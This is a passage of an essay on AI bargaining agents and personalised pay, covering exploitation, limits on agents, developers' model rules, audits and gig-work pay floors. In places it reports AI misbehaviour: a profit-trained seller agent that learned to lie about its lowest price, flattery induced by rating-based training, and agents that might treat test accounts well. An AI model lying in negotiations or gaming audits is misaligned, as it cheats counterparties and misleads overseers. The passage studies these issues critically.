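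Canada's Supreme Court applied a similar doctrine to a platform in *Uber v. Heller* (2020). Uber's standard contract required a Toronto food courier to take any dispute to arbitration in the Netherlands, at an upfront cost of US$14,500. The court held the clause invalid because it found great inequality of bargaining power and a very bad bargain. It did not require proof that Uber had knowingly taken advantage of the courier.

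The doctrine is poorly suited to the case of the $10 worker. Courts seldom overturn a deal because of the price alone, and few people would sue over $7.99. An agent could take that amount from each of a hundred thousand people without any one contract shocking a judge.

### A working definition

A firm bargains exploitatively with a person if three conditions hold:

1. The terms are worse for that person than the most profitable honest offer the firm could make to a stranger, meaning someone about whom it knows only what affects the cost or value of the deal.
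2. The firm gets those terms by using the person's urgent need, their lack of alternatives, or a false belief that it has caused.
3. The firm knows this, or would know it if it checked what its agent was doing.

The first condition uses Locke's distinction but replaces the competitive price, which is usually unknown, with the firm's own offer to a stranger. The third adapts an idea from Ferguson's earlier work, that exploiters believe they are wronging someone or ought to believe it. This third condition matters for AI agents because the seller trained on profit in the earlier experiment lied about its lowest price although nobody had programmed it to. A firm can't excuse such lies by saying that it never reads its agent's conversations.

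By this definition, the firm exploits the $10 worker if it pays $10.01 because the worker's rent is due. If the worker is instead the comfortable student, the same offer isn't exploitation unless the agent lied. The firm doesn't exploit the $22 worker, whom it would have offered only $18 had they been a stranger. A shop that charges Bill more just because he is rich doesn't exploit him, though Steinberg and Sugden would still object. The water seller exploits the hiker, even if the hiker gets 99.9 per cent of the gain. The definition excludes very low wages paid equally to everyone, and pay that is merely unpredictable. Both may be unjust, but neither depends on singling anyone out.

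A firm can check the first condition by running its agent on the same deal again without the information about the person's need or alternatives, and seeing whether the person gets a better offer.

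## What limits could be built into a firm's agent?

If the rerun produces a better offer, the agent is using the person's need or lack of alternatives against them. The firm can then change what the agent knows, what it may offer or say, or what it aims for.

### What the agent knows

A firm can keep certain facts from its agent, such as a worker's debts or the offers they have turned down. But the agent can sometimes infer these from other facts. Suppose 20 of every 100 couriers are short of cash. Sixteen of those 20 choose daily pay over weekly pay, and so do eight of the other 80. Without seeing anyone's bank balance, the agent can still work out that two thirds of the 24 couriers on daily pay are short of cash, compared with about one in twenty of the other 76.

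Finding such stand-ins requires tracing where each input comes from. Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (March 2026) recommends that firms publish a register of the algorithms that manage their workers. The register would list each algorithm's inputs, their sources and how much each input matters. If an input is a score from another algorithm, the firm would have to describe the data behind that score. A "reliability score" based partly on how often couriers ask for early payment would then be much harder to pass off as a measure of reliability.

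An agent can also learn from conversation what the firm has deliberately kept out of its database, such as when a courier mentions that the rent is due. To keep this information from affecting pay, the firm could use one program to talk to the courier and another to set the pay using only approved details, such as distance and time of day. But this would also exclude good reasons for higher pay that couriers mention. A courier who has to climb to the sixth floor because the lift is broken would get nothing extra unless the approved details included stairs.

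Even a limit that keeps information from the agent may not help the people it is meant to protect. In the two-offer game, far-sighted $10 workers usually did worse when the firm promised to forget their answers. Removing some of ZipRecruiter's data could also leave buyers slightly worse off than removing none.

### What the agent may offer

A firm could instead let the agent use any information but require that people who are alike in relevant respects get offers within a set band. Take the five equally productive workers again, with reservation wages of $10, $14, $18, $22 and $26 and work worth $30. If the firm knows all five reservation wages, these are its most profitable wages for different bands:

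| Largest gap between offers | Wages paid | Firm's gain | Workers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $18, $18, $18 | $36 | $12 |
| $2 | $16, $16, $18 | $40 | $8 |
| $5 | $17, $17, $18, $22 | $46 | $10 |
| $8 | $14, $14, $18, $22 | $52 | $4 |
| $16 | $10, $14, $18, $22, $26 | $60 | $0 |

The workers do worse with a $2 band than with a $5 one. A $2 band lets the firm cut the pay of two people it would have hired anyway, but it isn't wide enough to make a fourth hire worthwhile. With a $5 band, the firm hires the $22 worker too and has to pay everyone else at least $17 to stay within the band. Whoever sets the width therefore needs a fair idea of people's reservation wages. They also need to decide which characteristics are relevant for grouping workers, because a firm that can put couriers who answer within ten seconds in a separate group can offer that group less.

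A different rule would let the agent use personal information only to raise an offer above the firm's standard wage. In the previous section, a firm that did this with a standard wage of $18 hired all five workers and left none of them worse off. But a firm that can choose its standard wage would cut it to $10 and raise individual offers from there, because it no longer needs a high standard wage to attract the choosier workers. The rule works only if someone holds the standard wage at the level the firm would choose if it had no personal information.

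Limits on price gaps can also backfire when a seller knows only which group a buyer belongs to. Suppose a product costs nothing to make, a hundred students value it at amounts spread evenly from zero to $10, and a hundred professionals value it at amounts spread evenly from zero to $40. The seller earns the most by charging students $5 and professionals $20, and half of each group buys. If the gap can't exceed $12, the most profitable prices are $5.60 and $17.60. Six fewer students and six more professionals buy. Those professionals value the product at about $19 and those students at about $5, so the total gain to the seller and buyers rises by $81. If the two prices must be equal, the seller charges everyone $20, no student buys, and the total gain is $375 lower than with no limit.

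Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022), in *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, found the same pattern more generally for demand of this kind. A mild limit on the price gap raises the total gain, but a strict one may lower it. They also compared four things a fair seller might try to equalise between groups: the price, the share of people who buy, buyers' average gain, and the average value that non-buyers place on the product. They proved that even in simple cases a seller cannot equalise more than one of these. For example, when students pay $5 and professionals pay $20, the two groups have equal access to the product, but professionals pay four times as much.

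### What the agent may say

In the two-offer game, the wage a patient $10 worker would accept fell from $20.80 to $13.60 if they doubted that another offer would follow. An agent could therefore save the firm up to $7.20 by falsely telling this worker "there's hardly any work this week".

Limits on conduct would forbid this kind of statement, along with made-up deadlines, made-up rival offers and pretending to be human. The firm can enforce some of these limits automatically. Before the agent tells a supplier that a competitor has offered $95, for example, a separate program can look for that offer in the firm's records and block the message if it isn't there.

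Honesty does little to limit pressure, though, because a firm can make a deadline true by enforcing it. If the firm programs its agent to withdraw every offer after 60 seconds, the agent can honestly tell a courier that an offer expires in 60 seconds. If the firm programs it never to raise an offer, it can also honestly say "This is my final offer." An agent can also mislead by leaving things out, for example by telling a courier that five others are nearby but not that all five are busy.

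The firm could let its agent send only numbers. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, this limit raised the buyer's share of the surplus from 42 to 51 per cent when OpenAI's GPT-5-mini bargained with itself, but it shifted surplus towards the seller with Google's larger models. It therefore doesn't reliably protect the other side. Telling people that they are dealing with an AI doesn't reliably protect them either. Participants in Shen and Jin's experiments pushed back less against an algorithm than against a person, so disclosure might even cost people money.

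### What the agent aims for

An agent under all of these limits still tries to pay as little as it can. The firm could change the agent's goal to include the worker's gain.

The obvious way to do this is to have the agent count the worker's gain as well as the firm's, but at a discount, say 50 cents on the dollar. This changes nothing if the agent knows the worker's reservation wage. Another dollar for the worker costs the firm a dollar and counts for only 50 cents, so the agent still offers $10.01. If the worker's dollar counts for more than the firm's, the agent gives the worker the whole surplus. A discounted weight matters only when the agent is unsure of the reservation wage, as with the worker whose reservation wage was equally likely to be $24 or $28. An agent that maximised only profit offered $24 and lost half of these deals. If it counts the worker's dollar as more than 50 cents,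 it offers $28 and loses none.

A fixed share works better. If the agent must leave each worker a quarter of the surplus, a worker with reservation wage *r* gets

wage = *r* + ¼(30 − *r*)

This is the quarter share from the section on monopsony, which raised the five workers' total gain from $12 to $15. Individually, they do as follows:

| Reservation wage | Gain with $18 for all | Wage with a quarter share | Gain with a quarter share |
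|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | $8 | $15 | $5 |
| $14 | $4 | $18 | $4 |
| $18 | $0 | $21 | $3 |
| $22 | Not hired | $24 | $2 |
| $26 | Not hired | $27 | $1 |

The firm gains $45 instead of the $36 it would gain with a single wage. Only the $10 worker loses, and that worker probably has the fewest alternatives. Raising the share to 40 per cent would bring the $10 worker back to $18, but it would also bring the firm's gain back to $36. In this example, no fixed share makes the firm better off without hurting the $10 worker.

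The rule is a version of the Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash derived in 1950 from a few conditions that a reasonable agreement should meet. Between equally strong sides, it picks the wage *w* that maximises the product of their gains, (*w* − *r*) × (30 − *w*), which splits the surplus in half. For unequal sides, economists raise each gain to a power that reflects its side's strength. With ¼ for the worker and ¾ for the firm, the agent maximises

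(*w* − *r*)^¼ × (30 − *w*)^¾

and the worker gets a quarter. An agent that multiplies the gains cannot make up for leaving the worker nothing by earning more for the firm, because the product would be zero.

Nash's solution takes each side's alternatives as given. If a worker's reservation wage falls by a dollar, the quarter rule cuts their pay by 75 cents, whatever the reason for the fall. Suppose one worker's reservation wage is $10 only because the rent is due. Under the rule, that worker gets $15 for a job that would pay a stranger $18. This can still be exploitation by the definition in the previous section.

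The rule also depends on the value of the work and each worker's reservation wage, and people have reasons to misstate both. Suppose the firm tells its agent that the work is worth $26 instead of $30. The agent offers $14, $17, $20, $23 and $26, everyone still accepts, and the firm gains $50 instead of $45. Its records would show that each worker got a quarter of the surplus. The firm can also gain by understating a reservation wage. If the agent records $6 for the $10 worker, it offers $12 instead of $15. Workers have an incentive to overstate their reservation wages, since a $10 worker who convinces the agent that they need $22 gets $24.

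An auditor would need both numbers to catch this, but only the firm knows one and only the worker knows the other. Clever rules can't fully solve the problem. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when each side's value is private and neither can be sure a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary arrangement can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money.

Kallus and Zhou (2021), in *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing*, avoid part of the difficulty by focusing on measures that don't require anyone's reservation value, such as the prices people face and who gets the product. They argue that the right measure depends on what is for sale. Getting a vaccine to more people, which personalised subsidies may do, probably matters more than charging everyone the same price. For pay, a minimum hourly rate is much easier to check than a share of the surplus.

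### What AI developers ask of their models

Many firms will build their agents on another company's model, and some model developers publish rules for how their models should behave.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude works for "operators", the businesses that build products on it, and "users", the people who talk to it through those products. When Claude negotiates for them, it should be honest and considerate to the other side "but without representing their interests". Hard bargaining is therefore allowed if it is honest. Claude could offer the $10 worker $10.01 and refuse to go higher, but it could not falsely claim that another worker would do the job for $9.

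The distinction between users and other parties is harder to apply when a firm's agent bargains with people inside the firm's own app. A courier who messages Claude in the app seems to count as a user, so Claude is supposed to help the courier and care about their wellbeing while following the firm's instructions. Anthropic also gives users some protections that the firm can't remove, including one against manipulation through false urgency. A small supplier who bargains with the same agent by email looks more like the other side in a negotiation. The firm could therefore change how Claude is supposed to treat people just by changing how it contacts them.

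In the October 2025 version of its equivalent document, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) told its models to protect a business's confidential information by refusing to answer instead of lying. A buyer who asks for a shop's lowest price should presumably get a refusal. The document allowed lying only as a last resort, for example when even a refusal would reveal a secret that the business had marked as confidential. That exception could matter in haggling, because an agent that won't say whether it would accept $20 may reveal that it would.

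The same document included a rule that models should ignore irrelevant details and apply the same standards in similar cases. In its example, two students, Mike and Maria, submit identical proofs and should get identical marks. The rule clearly bars an agent from paying Maria less because she is a woman. Whether it also bars paying her less because she would accept less is less clear, since a firm could argue that a reservation wage is relevant to a wage offer.

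In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following social and professional norms (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Care might restrain an agent that notices someone is desperate, although the professional norms of car dealers and purchasing managers allow plenty of hard bargaining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judges the new version similar to the old one in practice. One addition is that a model should not get round a prohibition by delegating, so an agent that may not lie to a courier should not have a second agent lie for it.

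Microsoft published a 37-page draft code in September 2026, which it intends to use from 2027. The code focuses on keeping humans in control of AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*), and its guiding idea is that "people matter more than AI" (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Microsoft publishes AI code of conduct*). An agent that pays the $10 worker $10.01 because its owner told it to is under human control, so these principles do not settle what an AI owes to one person when it is working for another.

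The developers admit that their models may not follow the rules. Anthropic warns in the introduction to *Claude's Constitution* that Claude may not always live up to the document, and says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes a similar admission from OpenAI, that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

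*SpecEval* (2025) tested models against their developers' published rules and found significant gaps between the rules and the models' behaviour. It also describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model excessively flattering even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged flattery. OpenAI partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training a bargaining agent on profit could likewise produce behaviour that the firm's rules discourage. The seller that learned to lie about its lowest price was rewarded according to the price it got, with no penalty for lying. A tester could check whether such training makes an agent less honest by having buyers ask it, before and after training, whether anyone else is interested when nobody is, and counting the false answers.

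### Paired audits

An outsider can check for personalised offers without seeing inside the agent by using paired counterparties, such as the nurses with different debts in the test suggested earlier. When the agent bargains, both members of a pair also have to follow the same script, for example by refusing the first offer in the same words. If the nurse with more debt consistently gets lower offers, the agent is responding to debt or to something the auditor changed along with it.

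One pair proves little, because an agent built on a language model may make different offers to the same person on different days. The auditor should also run pairs with no difference between the workers, to see how much offers vary by chance. If offers for the same job typically vary by about $2 (the standard deviation), the auditor needs about 250 pairs for a good chance of detecting an average difference of 50 cents. Running that many pairs would take a lot of volunteers, but software playing the part of the worker could do it easily.

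Changing only one trait can also make an agent look fairer than it is. The couriers described earlier took their earnings daily because they were short of cash. If the auditor gives one counterparty a large debt but has both take their earnings weekly, an agent that relies on payment habits will treat them the same. So the auditor should run two tests, one that changes only the debt and another that also changes the habits that usually go with it. A difference that appears only in the second test suggests that the agent is using those habits as a stand-in for debt. If the trait is a history of refusing offers, the auditor has to build up that history over weeks before running the comparison.

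A firm might also detect the test accounts and treat them well. Unfair treatment is harder to hide if the auditor gets a copy of the agent and can replay real negotiations with one fact changed. If the auditor can't get a copy, firms could publish their own comparisons. Privacy International suggests that when an algorithm is too complex to describe in ordinary terms, firms may need to give examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs.

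Paired tests detect differences between people, so an agent that treats everyone equally badly would pass. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* uses a complementary method, comparing each agent's deals with the theoretical solution to the bargaining game and measuring how much surplus the two sides create, who gets it and how often somebody accepts a loss. Researchers must know both sides' values to use this method, so they can test an agent in a game before a firm uses it but can't assess a real deal, such as the one a courier got for their latest shift.

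### Why would a firm go first?

A quarter share costs the firm $15 compared with perfectly personalised offers. A rival that makes such offers pays the $10 worker $10.01, while the fairer firm pays $15. The rival can use the difference to charge its customers less, so a firm could lose customers if it is the only one to adopt limits.

The limit could also help the firm attract better workers, or more of them, if workers know about it. A worker who can choose between $15 and $10.01 for the same job will take the $15. But workers have to believe the firm, and one who sees only their own offers can't tell whether they are getting a quarter of the surplus or less. An independent audit might convince them, but without one the firm pays higher wages and gets little in return.

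Some limits benefit the firm that adopts them. A firm with far-sighted workers usually earned more in the two-offer game when it could bind itself to forget their answers. A firm that depends on its reputation may also want to avoid a scandal like the one that ended Instacart's price tests within two weeks. Firms have the least reason to adopt such limits when people are short-sighted or have no alternatives, which is also when firms can take the most from them with personalised offers.

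Limits that an AI developer builds into its model apply to every firm that uses the model, but firms can choose a different one. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found that when leading models from different companies bargained with each other, swapping which model bought and which sold changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Firms therefore have a reason to look for a model that bargains aggressively, and a developer that makes its model gentler may lose their business.

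### An agent for the worker or buyer

People could also have agents of their own, which would not require anyone to inspect the firm's agent or define which people are alike. An agent can compare offers from several firms, keep its user's reservation value secret and keep haggling after a person would have tired and given up. If these agents bargained well enough to split every surplus equally, the five workers would earn $20, $22, $24, $26 and $28. Their total gain would be $30, compared with $12 under a single wage, and all five would be better off.

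A worker's agent can negotiate better pay only if the firm is willing to bargain. If the firm has programmed its agent never to improve an offer, the worker's agent can only accept $10.01 or refuse it. It then helps mainly by finding another employer. An agent is therefore more useful to someone buying headphones, who can choose among many shops, than to a courier who gets most of their income from one app. Even with an equal split, a worker who would accept $10 earns $8 less than one who would accept no less than $26 for the same job, because a good agent doesn't remove the effects of having few alternatives.

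The agent's quality matters too. People with weaker agents got worse prices in Anthropic's office market and didn't notice. A cheap agent is not always much worse, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* replaced a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini against the same seller, and the buyer's share fell only from 37.9 to 35.2 per cent. The paper also cites an experiment by Imas and colleagues in which agents inherited and amplified differences between the people who instructed them. If that holds generally, people who are worst at bargaining for themselves may also get the least from an agent.

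A person's agent needs limits as well. It should have a separate check that blocks any deal worse than its user's reservation value, since weaker models sometimes accept such deals. It should also be more discreet than the shoppers' agents in the headphone experiment. OpenAI told its models that before sharing private information, they should consider whether the recipient is trustworthy and whether sharing it is part of what the user asked for. An agent that follows that rule might still reveal that its user wants to spend little by asking which headphones are cheapest.

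## What happens when the law sets pay floors, equal offers or a cap on the platform's cut?

A firm that limits its own agent may lose business to rivals that don't, but a law binds every firm. A law can also restrict the offers without anyone having to inspect the agents.

### A floor, equal offers or both

Take the five workers with reservation wages of $10, $14, $18, $22 and $26, whose work is worth $30 each. The firm knows every reservation wage. These are its most profitable wages under different rules:

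| Rule | Wages paid | Workers' gain | Firm's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal offers, no floor | $10, $14, $18, $22, $26 | $0 | $60 |
| Equal offers, no floor | $18, $18, $18 | $12 | $36 |
| Personal offers, $18 floor | $18, $18, $18, $22, $26 | $12 | $48 |
| Equal offers, $22 floor | $22, $22, $22, $22 | $24 | $32 |
| Personal offers, $22 floor | $22, $22, $22, $22, $26 | $24 | $36 |

Equal offers protect the workers with the lowest reservation wages, but the workers with reservation wages of $22 and $26 lose their jobs. An $18 floor gives workers the same total surplus of $12 and keeps all five jobs. The firm can't pay anyone less than $18, but it can still offer one person $26 without giving the others a raise.

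A floor can also increase hiring under equal offers. Without one, hiring the $22 worker means paying three other people $4 more each. With a $22 floor, the firm must pay those three $22 anyway, so hiring the $22 worker costs it only $22. This is the usual argument for a minimum wage under monopsony.

A $14 floor is too low, though. With personal offers, the workers gain only $4 between them, less than they would get from equal offers alone. To match equal offers, the floor must be $18, the wage the firm would choose if it had to pay everyone the same. A regulator that acts early can see this wage in the firm's job adverts, but it has to estimate the wage once the firm makes only private offers.

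In this example, a floor destroys no jobs until it passes $30, because all five workers are equally productive and the firm has no other costs. Suppose instead that the $14 worker's output is worth only $20. The firm still hires this worker under an $18 floor, but not under a $22 floor. Or suppose each of the five produces $30 of output but the firm has fixed costs of $40. With personal offers, it makes $8 after those costs under an $18 floor but loses $4 under a $22 floor, so the higher floor could eventually put it out of business.

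The example also assumes that everyone the firm hires has work for the whole hour. On a platform, people can spend part of the hour logged on and waiting for tasks, so a higher rate per task does not always raise hourly pay.

### Seattle's floor for each delivery

In January 2024 Seattle set minimum pay for app-based deliveries at 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile, or $5 if that is more. Paid time starts when the courier accepts the job, and tips don't count towards the minimum. A 20-minute, four-mile delivery must therefore pay at least $11.76.

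In *Delivering Higher Pay?*, An, Garin and Kovak (2025) studied the law using records from Gridwise, an app that gig workers use to track their earnings across platforms. They compared couriers who had worked mainly in Seattle with couriers elsewhere in Washington State, before and after the law took effect. The main comparison covers 377 Seattle couriers and 908 others who had been doing more than about 20 deliveries a month.

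The platforms complied. Average base pay for a Seattle delivery rose from $5.37 to $12.52. Seattle couriers' average base pay across all their deliveries rose by less, about $4.09, because roughly half of those deliveries were outside the city. Their tips fell by $1.51 per delivery, and other payments from the apps, mostly top-ups to meet the minimum, rose by 92 cents. Altogether they earned $3.56 more per delivery, up from $10.37.

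But couriers also made about 26 per cent fewer deliveries. A courier who went from 100 deliveries a month at $10.37 each to 74 at $13.93 would have seen monthly earnings go from $1,037 to $1,031. After the first month, An and colleagues found no effect on monthly earnings. They also found no clear fall in hours worked, though that estimate is imprecise. On the two apps with detailed timings, the wait between deliveries roughly doubled, rising by about five minutes, and couriers drove further to their next pick-up.

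The platforms caused some of this. DoorDash, Instacart and Uber Eats added a fee of about $5 to Seattle orders, which probably put off some customers. Uber Eats and Instacart also stopped letting customers tip at checkout, and tips fell most on those two apps. If tips per delivery had not fallen, couriers would have earned more overall. An and colleagues suggest that the companies may have designed some of these changes to turn people against the law. In that case, the law's long-run effects could be better for couriers than its effects in the first six months.

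Their main explanation, however, is that almost anyone can become a courier. Suppose couriers can earn $20 an hour in other jobs, and they make two deliveries an hour at $10 each. If a law raises the rate to $14, they earn $28 an hour at first, but more people log on until each courier makes only 1.43 deliveries an hour and earns $20 again. In An and colleagues' model, a pay floor for each task raises earnings only if entry is restricted and the number of orders falls by a smaller percentage than pay rises.

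The evidence for entry by new couriers is suggestive. Within three months, newcomers were making most of the deliveries in Seattle, while elsewhere in the state existing couriers still made twice as many as newcomers. But relative to the size of each market before the law, newcomers made about as many deliveries in Seattle as elsewhere. Newcomers' share rose in Seattle because existing couriers made fewer deliveries. A fall in customer orders may therefore explain more of the result than an increase in new couriers.

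If entry really is that easy, it also limits how much a platform can take through personalised offers, because the platform has little power over people who can earn the same elsewhere and readily leave. The couriers most at risk from these offers are those without that option, and we can learn little about them from averages across all couriers.

### New York's floor and the lockouts

New York City's minimum pay for ride-hailing trips, in force since February 2019, is meant to cover drivers' waiting time as well as the trips themselves. The city sets rates per mile and per minute, then divides them by the utilisation rate, the share of drivers' working time they spend with a passenger. If that share is 50 per cent, a driver must get at least $40 for a trip worth $20 at the basic rates. Companies that sign up too many drivers therefore have to pay more for each trip.

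The early results of New York City's pay standard for drivers were good. Koustas, Parrott and Reich (2020), in *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard*, analysed 500 million trips and found that drivers' average hourly pay before expenses rose 8.8 per cent, from $28.27 in June 2018 to $30.75 in June 2019. Passengers waited about a minute less. Fares rose 5.9 per cent, but they also rose in Chicago, which had no such rule, and the companies absorbed some of the cost by taking a smaller commission.

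One reason New York may have done better than Seattle is that it limits the number of ride-hailing cars. The city had 14 per cent fewer licensed vehicles in early 2026 than in August 2019. Under the limit, drivers without a licensed car may have to rent one. The city estimates that the full cost of driving a petrol car is $1.03 a mile if it is rented and 75 cents if the driver owns it. Some of the gain from higher pay may therefore go to whoever holds the licence.

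The utilisation rate also gave the companies a reason to keep drivers off the apps. Under the old formula, described in the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025), the companies could divide the basic rates by 58 per cent if utilisation across the industry had been at least 53 per cent the year before. Otherwise, they had to divide by the actual figure. For a trip worth $20 at the basic rates, a fall in utilisation from 53 to 52 per cent would raise the minimum pay from $34.48 to $38.46.

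The city had expected the companies to stop recruiting, but they kept recruiting and, in 2019 and again in 2024, locked existing drivers out of the app, sometimes in the middle of a shift. Some drivers reported losing nearly half their income. Hourly pay statistics can understate this loss because they don't count the hours when drivers can't log in.

A floor on total hourly earnings, with the platform making up any shortfall, creates a similar incentive to restrict access to work. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) simulates such a rule in Amsterdam. In the simulated lockout strategy, the platform admits one driver for every ten travellers and favours the most loyal. If 20 drivers want to serve 100 travellers, only ten get in. A real platform could treat drivers as loyal if they accept whatever it offers, and so give work to those who rarely hold out for more.

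New York changed its rules in June 2025. The commission now sets fixed utilisation rates and changes them only after public consultation, so a lockout no longer lowers the minimum automatically. Companies must give drivers 72 hours' notice before keeping them off the app for a day, and once they let a driver log in, they must allow access for at least 16 hours. Each breach carries a $500 fine. But companies can still restrict drivers without notice for turning down too many trips, so a driver who refuses low offers to try to raise future ones could lose access.

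The same rule raised the minimum by about 5 per cent, to $29.07 for a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles. Lyft warned that higher pay would raise fares, reduce demand and perhaps force it to remove drivers. Uber welcomed the end of the automatic link to utilisation and said in Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* that it expected no more lockouts. Uber was already keeping new drivers on a waiting list.

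Demand has held up so far. The New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review Report and Determination* (2026) counts 4.9 per cent more Uber and Lyft trips in December 2025 than a year earlier, although the average passenger's wait rose from 4.8 to 5.4 minutes between January 2025 and January 2026. The median driver still grossed between $1,100 and $1,400 a week, about the same as in every year since 2021, even though the city had raised the minimum rates several times. (It raised them by another 3.36 per cent in March 2026, to match inflation.) Drivers may have worked fewer hours for the same money, or spent more of their hours waiting, but we can't tell which from weekly totals.

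### Guaranteeing a share of the fare

A floor set in dollars has to be raised regularly to keep up with costs, while a guaranteed share of the fare rises whenever fares do. If customers pay $30 for each of the five workers' jobs, guaranteeing each worker 70 per cent is the same as setting a $21 floor. But if the platform cuts its price to $20, each worker is guaranteed only $14.

In February 2024 Lyft promised American drivers at least 70 per cent of what their passengers paid each week, after external fees such as taxes and insurance. If a driver's share fell short, Lyft made up the difference. According to Lyft (2024), about 15 in 100 drivers had received less than 70 per cent in any given week of the previous year, and almost two thirds had done so at least once.

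A weekly guarantee still lets Lyft keep a large share of a single fare. Suppose a driver completes two trips in a week, for which passengers pay $40 and $20 after external fees. The driver gets $24 for the first and $18 for the second. The total of $42 is exactly 70 per cent of $60, so Lyft owes nothing more, even though it kept 40 per cent of the larger fare. Perhaps the $40 trip ended near the driver's home and Lyft predicted that the driver would accept less for it. The platform can meet the guarantee by taking more on trips a driver wants and less on trips the driver would otherwise refuse.

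Lyft's promise still protects each driver more than a limit on the platform's average share would, because Lyft had to reach 70 per cent for every driver separately. A platform can keep the same average while taking more from easy-going drivers and less from choosy ones. In the Oxford audit, Uber's median take rate rose to 29 per cent although the mean didn't change.

Li and colleagues studied the policy using Lyft's data on 47 million rides in and around Los Angeles. Lyft introduced the guarantee and began showing drivers how it split each fare at the same time, three months earlier in Los Angeles than in neighbouring areas. Depending on the comparison, drivers worked between 9 and 33 per cent more hours for Lyft, and their hourly earnings rose by between 18 and 81 per cent. Lyft's revenue per hour also rose. Li and colleagues conclude that platforms' own guarantees may be a workable substitute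 for legal minimum pay.

The size of these gains is hard to accept. The data count weeks without any driving as zero earnings, and drivers joined the scheme only by completing a trip in Los Angeles, so some of the measured increase may come from comparing people who were driving with people who weren't. The smallest estimates come from a stricter comparison of 1,335 regular drivers with their own records from the year before. Even this comparison counts working time only from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger, so the study can't rule out longer waits between trips like those that cancelled out Seattle's pay rise.

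It is also unclear how much of the increase in hours the guarantee itself caused. Drivers who had received more than 70 per cent in every week before the policy increased their hours by 31 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for other drivers. Seeing how Lyft split the fare may have encouraged both groups to work more, or the method may overstate the change for both.

Lyft has since replaced the promise with a cap. Lyft's *An update for drivers* (2026) announced that from 1 May 2026 the company would keep no more than 30 per cent of what a driver's passengers pay in a month. The cap can leave drivers with less than the old promise did, because it is based on the whole fare rather than what remains after external fees. In an example from Axios' *Lyft promises cash payments for some drivers* (2024), $24 of a $100 fare went to external fees. The old promise guaranteed the driver 70 per cent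 of the remaining $76, or $53.20. Under the new cap, Lyft can keep $30, which leaves the driver $46.

The comparison is slightly unfair to Lyft, which now pays card-processing and some other costs from its own share. Those costs would have to reach $7.20 on a $100 fare to make the driver's minimum as high as before. Lyft says that its fee averages about 14 per cent, so most drivers will rarely reach the cap. But Lyft can take high cuts from a driver for a week or two before later trips bring the monthly average back down, and a company can change a voluntary promise with two weeks' notice.

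In May 2026, Indonesia's President Prabowo Subianto announced a legal cap of 8 per cent on the platforms' cut. *GoTo, Grab to cut driver commissions to 8% in Indonesia* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two companies then said they would lower their commission on motorcycle trips from 20 to 8 per cent from 1 July. Within a month, Kusnadi (2026) argued in an opinion piece, *Gig platforms evade commission caps through hidden fees*, that platforms were getting round the cap.

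A platform could get around a cap on its commission by adding a separate fee. On a $2 ride, lowering the commission from 20 per cent to 8 per cent reduces it from 40 cents to 16 cents. If the platform adds a 24-cent "service fee" to the passenger's bill, it still collects 40 cents. A cap on everything the platform keeps is harder to avoid, but someone has to decide which insurance and processing costs count as the platform's own.

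### Should the law ban individual pay?

Floors and caps leave a firm free to pay two people differently for the same work. In Equitable Growth's *Algorithmic wage discrimination requires policy solutions that enforce predictability*, Dubal proposes an outright ban on the practice that workers could not waive. Dubal argues that classing gig workers as employees would not be enough, because American minimum wages are low and the law doesn't always require employers to pay for waiting time. A firm that met those rules could still personalise pay above the minimum.

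The TUC wants Britain to end dynamic pay altogether. Its main argument, which the five-worker table doesn't cover, is that if every job has its own price, a union has no rate to negotiate and a worker can't tell whether a payment is wrong. Mehmet, a London driver in its case studies, describes offers of £6 or £7 for journeys that used to pay £15, with about six seconds to decide. A pay floor would remove the worst of those offers, but Mehmet still wouldn't know what next week's work will pay.

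The TUC's proposal, however, covers much more than personalised offers. It would also end the $3 rain bonus that goes to every courier in a city, and without such bonuses, platforms may struggle to find couriers in bad weather. Dubal leaves open whether a ban should still allow algorithms to change pay if the change applies to everyone. Such a ban would keep the rain bonus but stop firms from paying one courier $14 and another $18 for the same trip. It would still need a rule about who gets offered which trips, or a platform could send the badly paid ones to the couriers most likely to accept them.

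Even the narrower ban can eliminate jobs. With a $22 floor, the five workers gain $24 in total whether or not the firm can make personal offers, but an equal-pay rule leaves the $26 worker without a job. A ban may also hurt workers when employers compete for them. In the earlier example of two warehouses, personal offers raised the average wage from $22 to $26.

Zephyr Teachout, a law professor at Fordham University, suggests limiting the ban to companies with a controlling market share. This would target the firms that can do the most harm and leave the competing warehouses alone. But market share is only a rough guide to power over workers, because a small app can have a lot of power over a courier whom the larger apps have rejected.

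A narrower rule would restrict the reasons for paying people differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Move Algorithmic-Driven Pay and Scheduling Systems From Surveillance Pay to Fair Wages* proposes letting employers pay more for seniority, skills, night shifts or dangerous work, but not adjust pay using personal data unrelated to the job. Its models for enforcement are bills in several states, including one in Colorado that the governor vetoed. Under this rule, the $26 worker could still get a higher offer for a qualification or a late shift, but not just because they are harder to attract.

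A government could tax the profit from personal offers instead of restricting pay. If the firm earns $60 from the five workers and pays 40 per cent of it in tax, it keeps $36, the same as it would earn with equal offers. The tax raises $24, or $4.80 for each worker if shared equally. The workers would gain the same total from a $22 floor, but $12 of it would go to the $10 worker.

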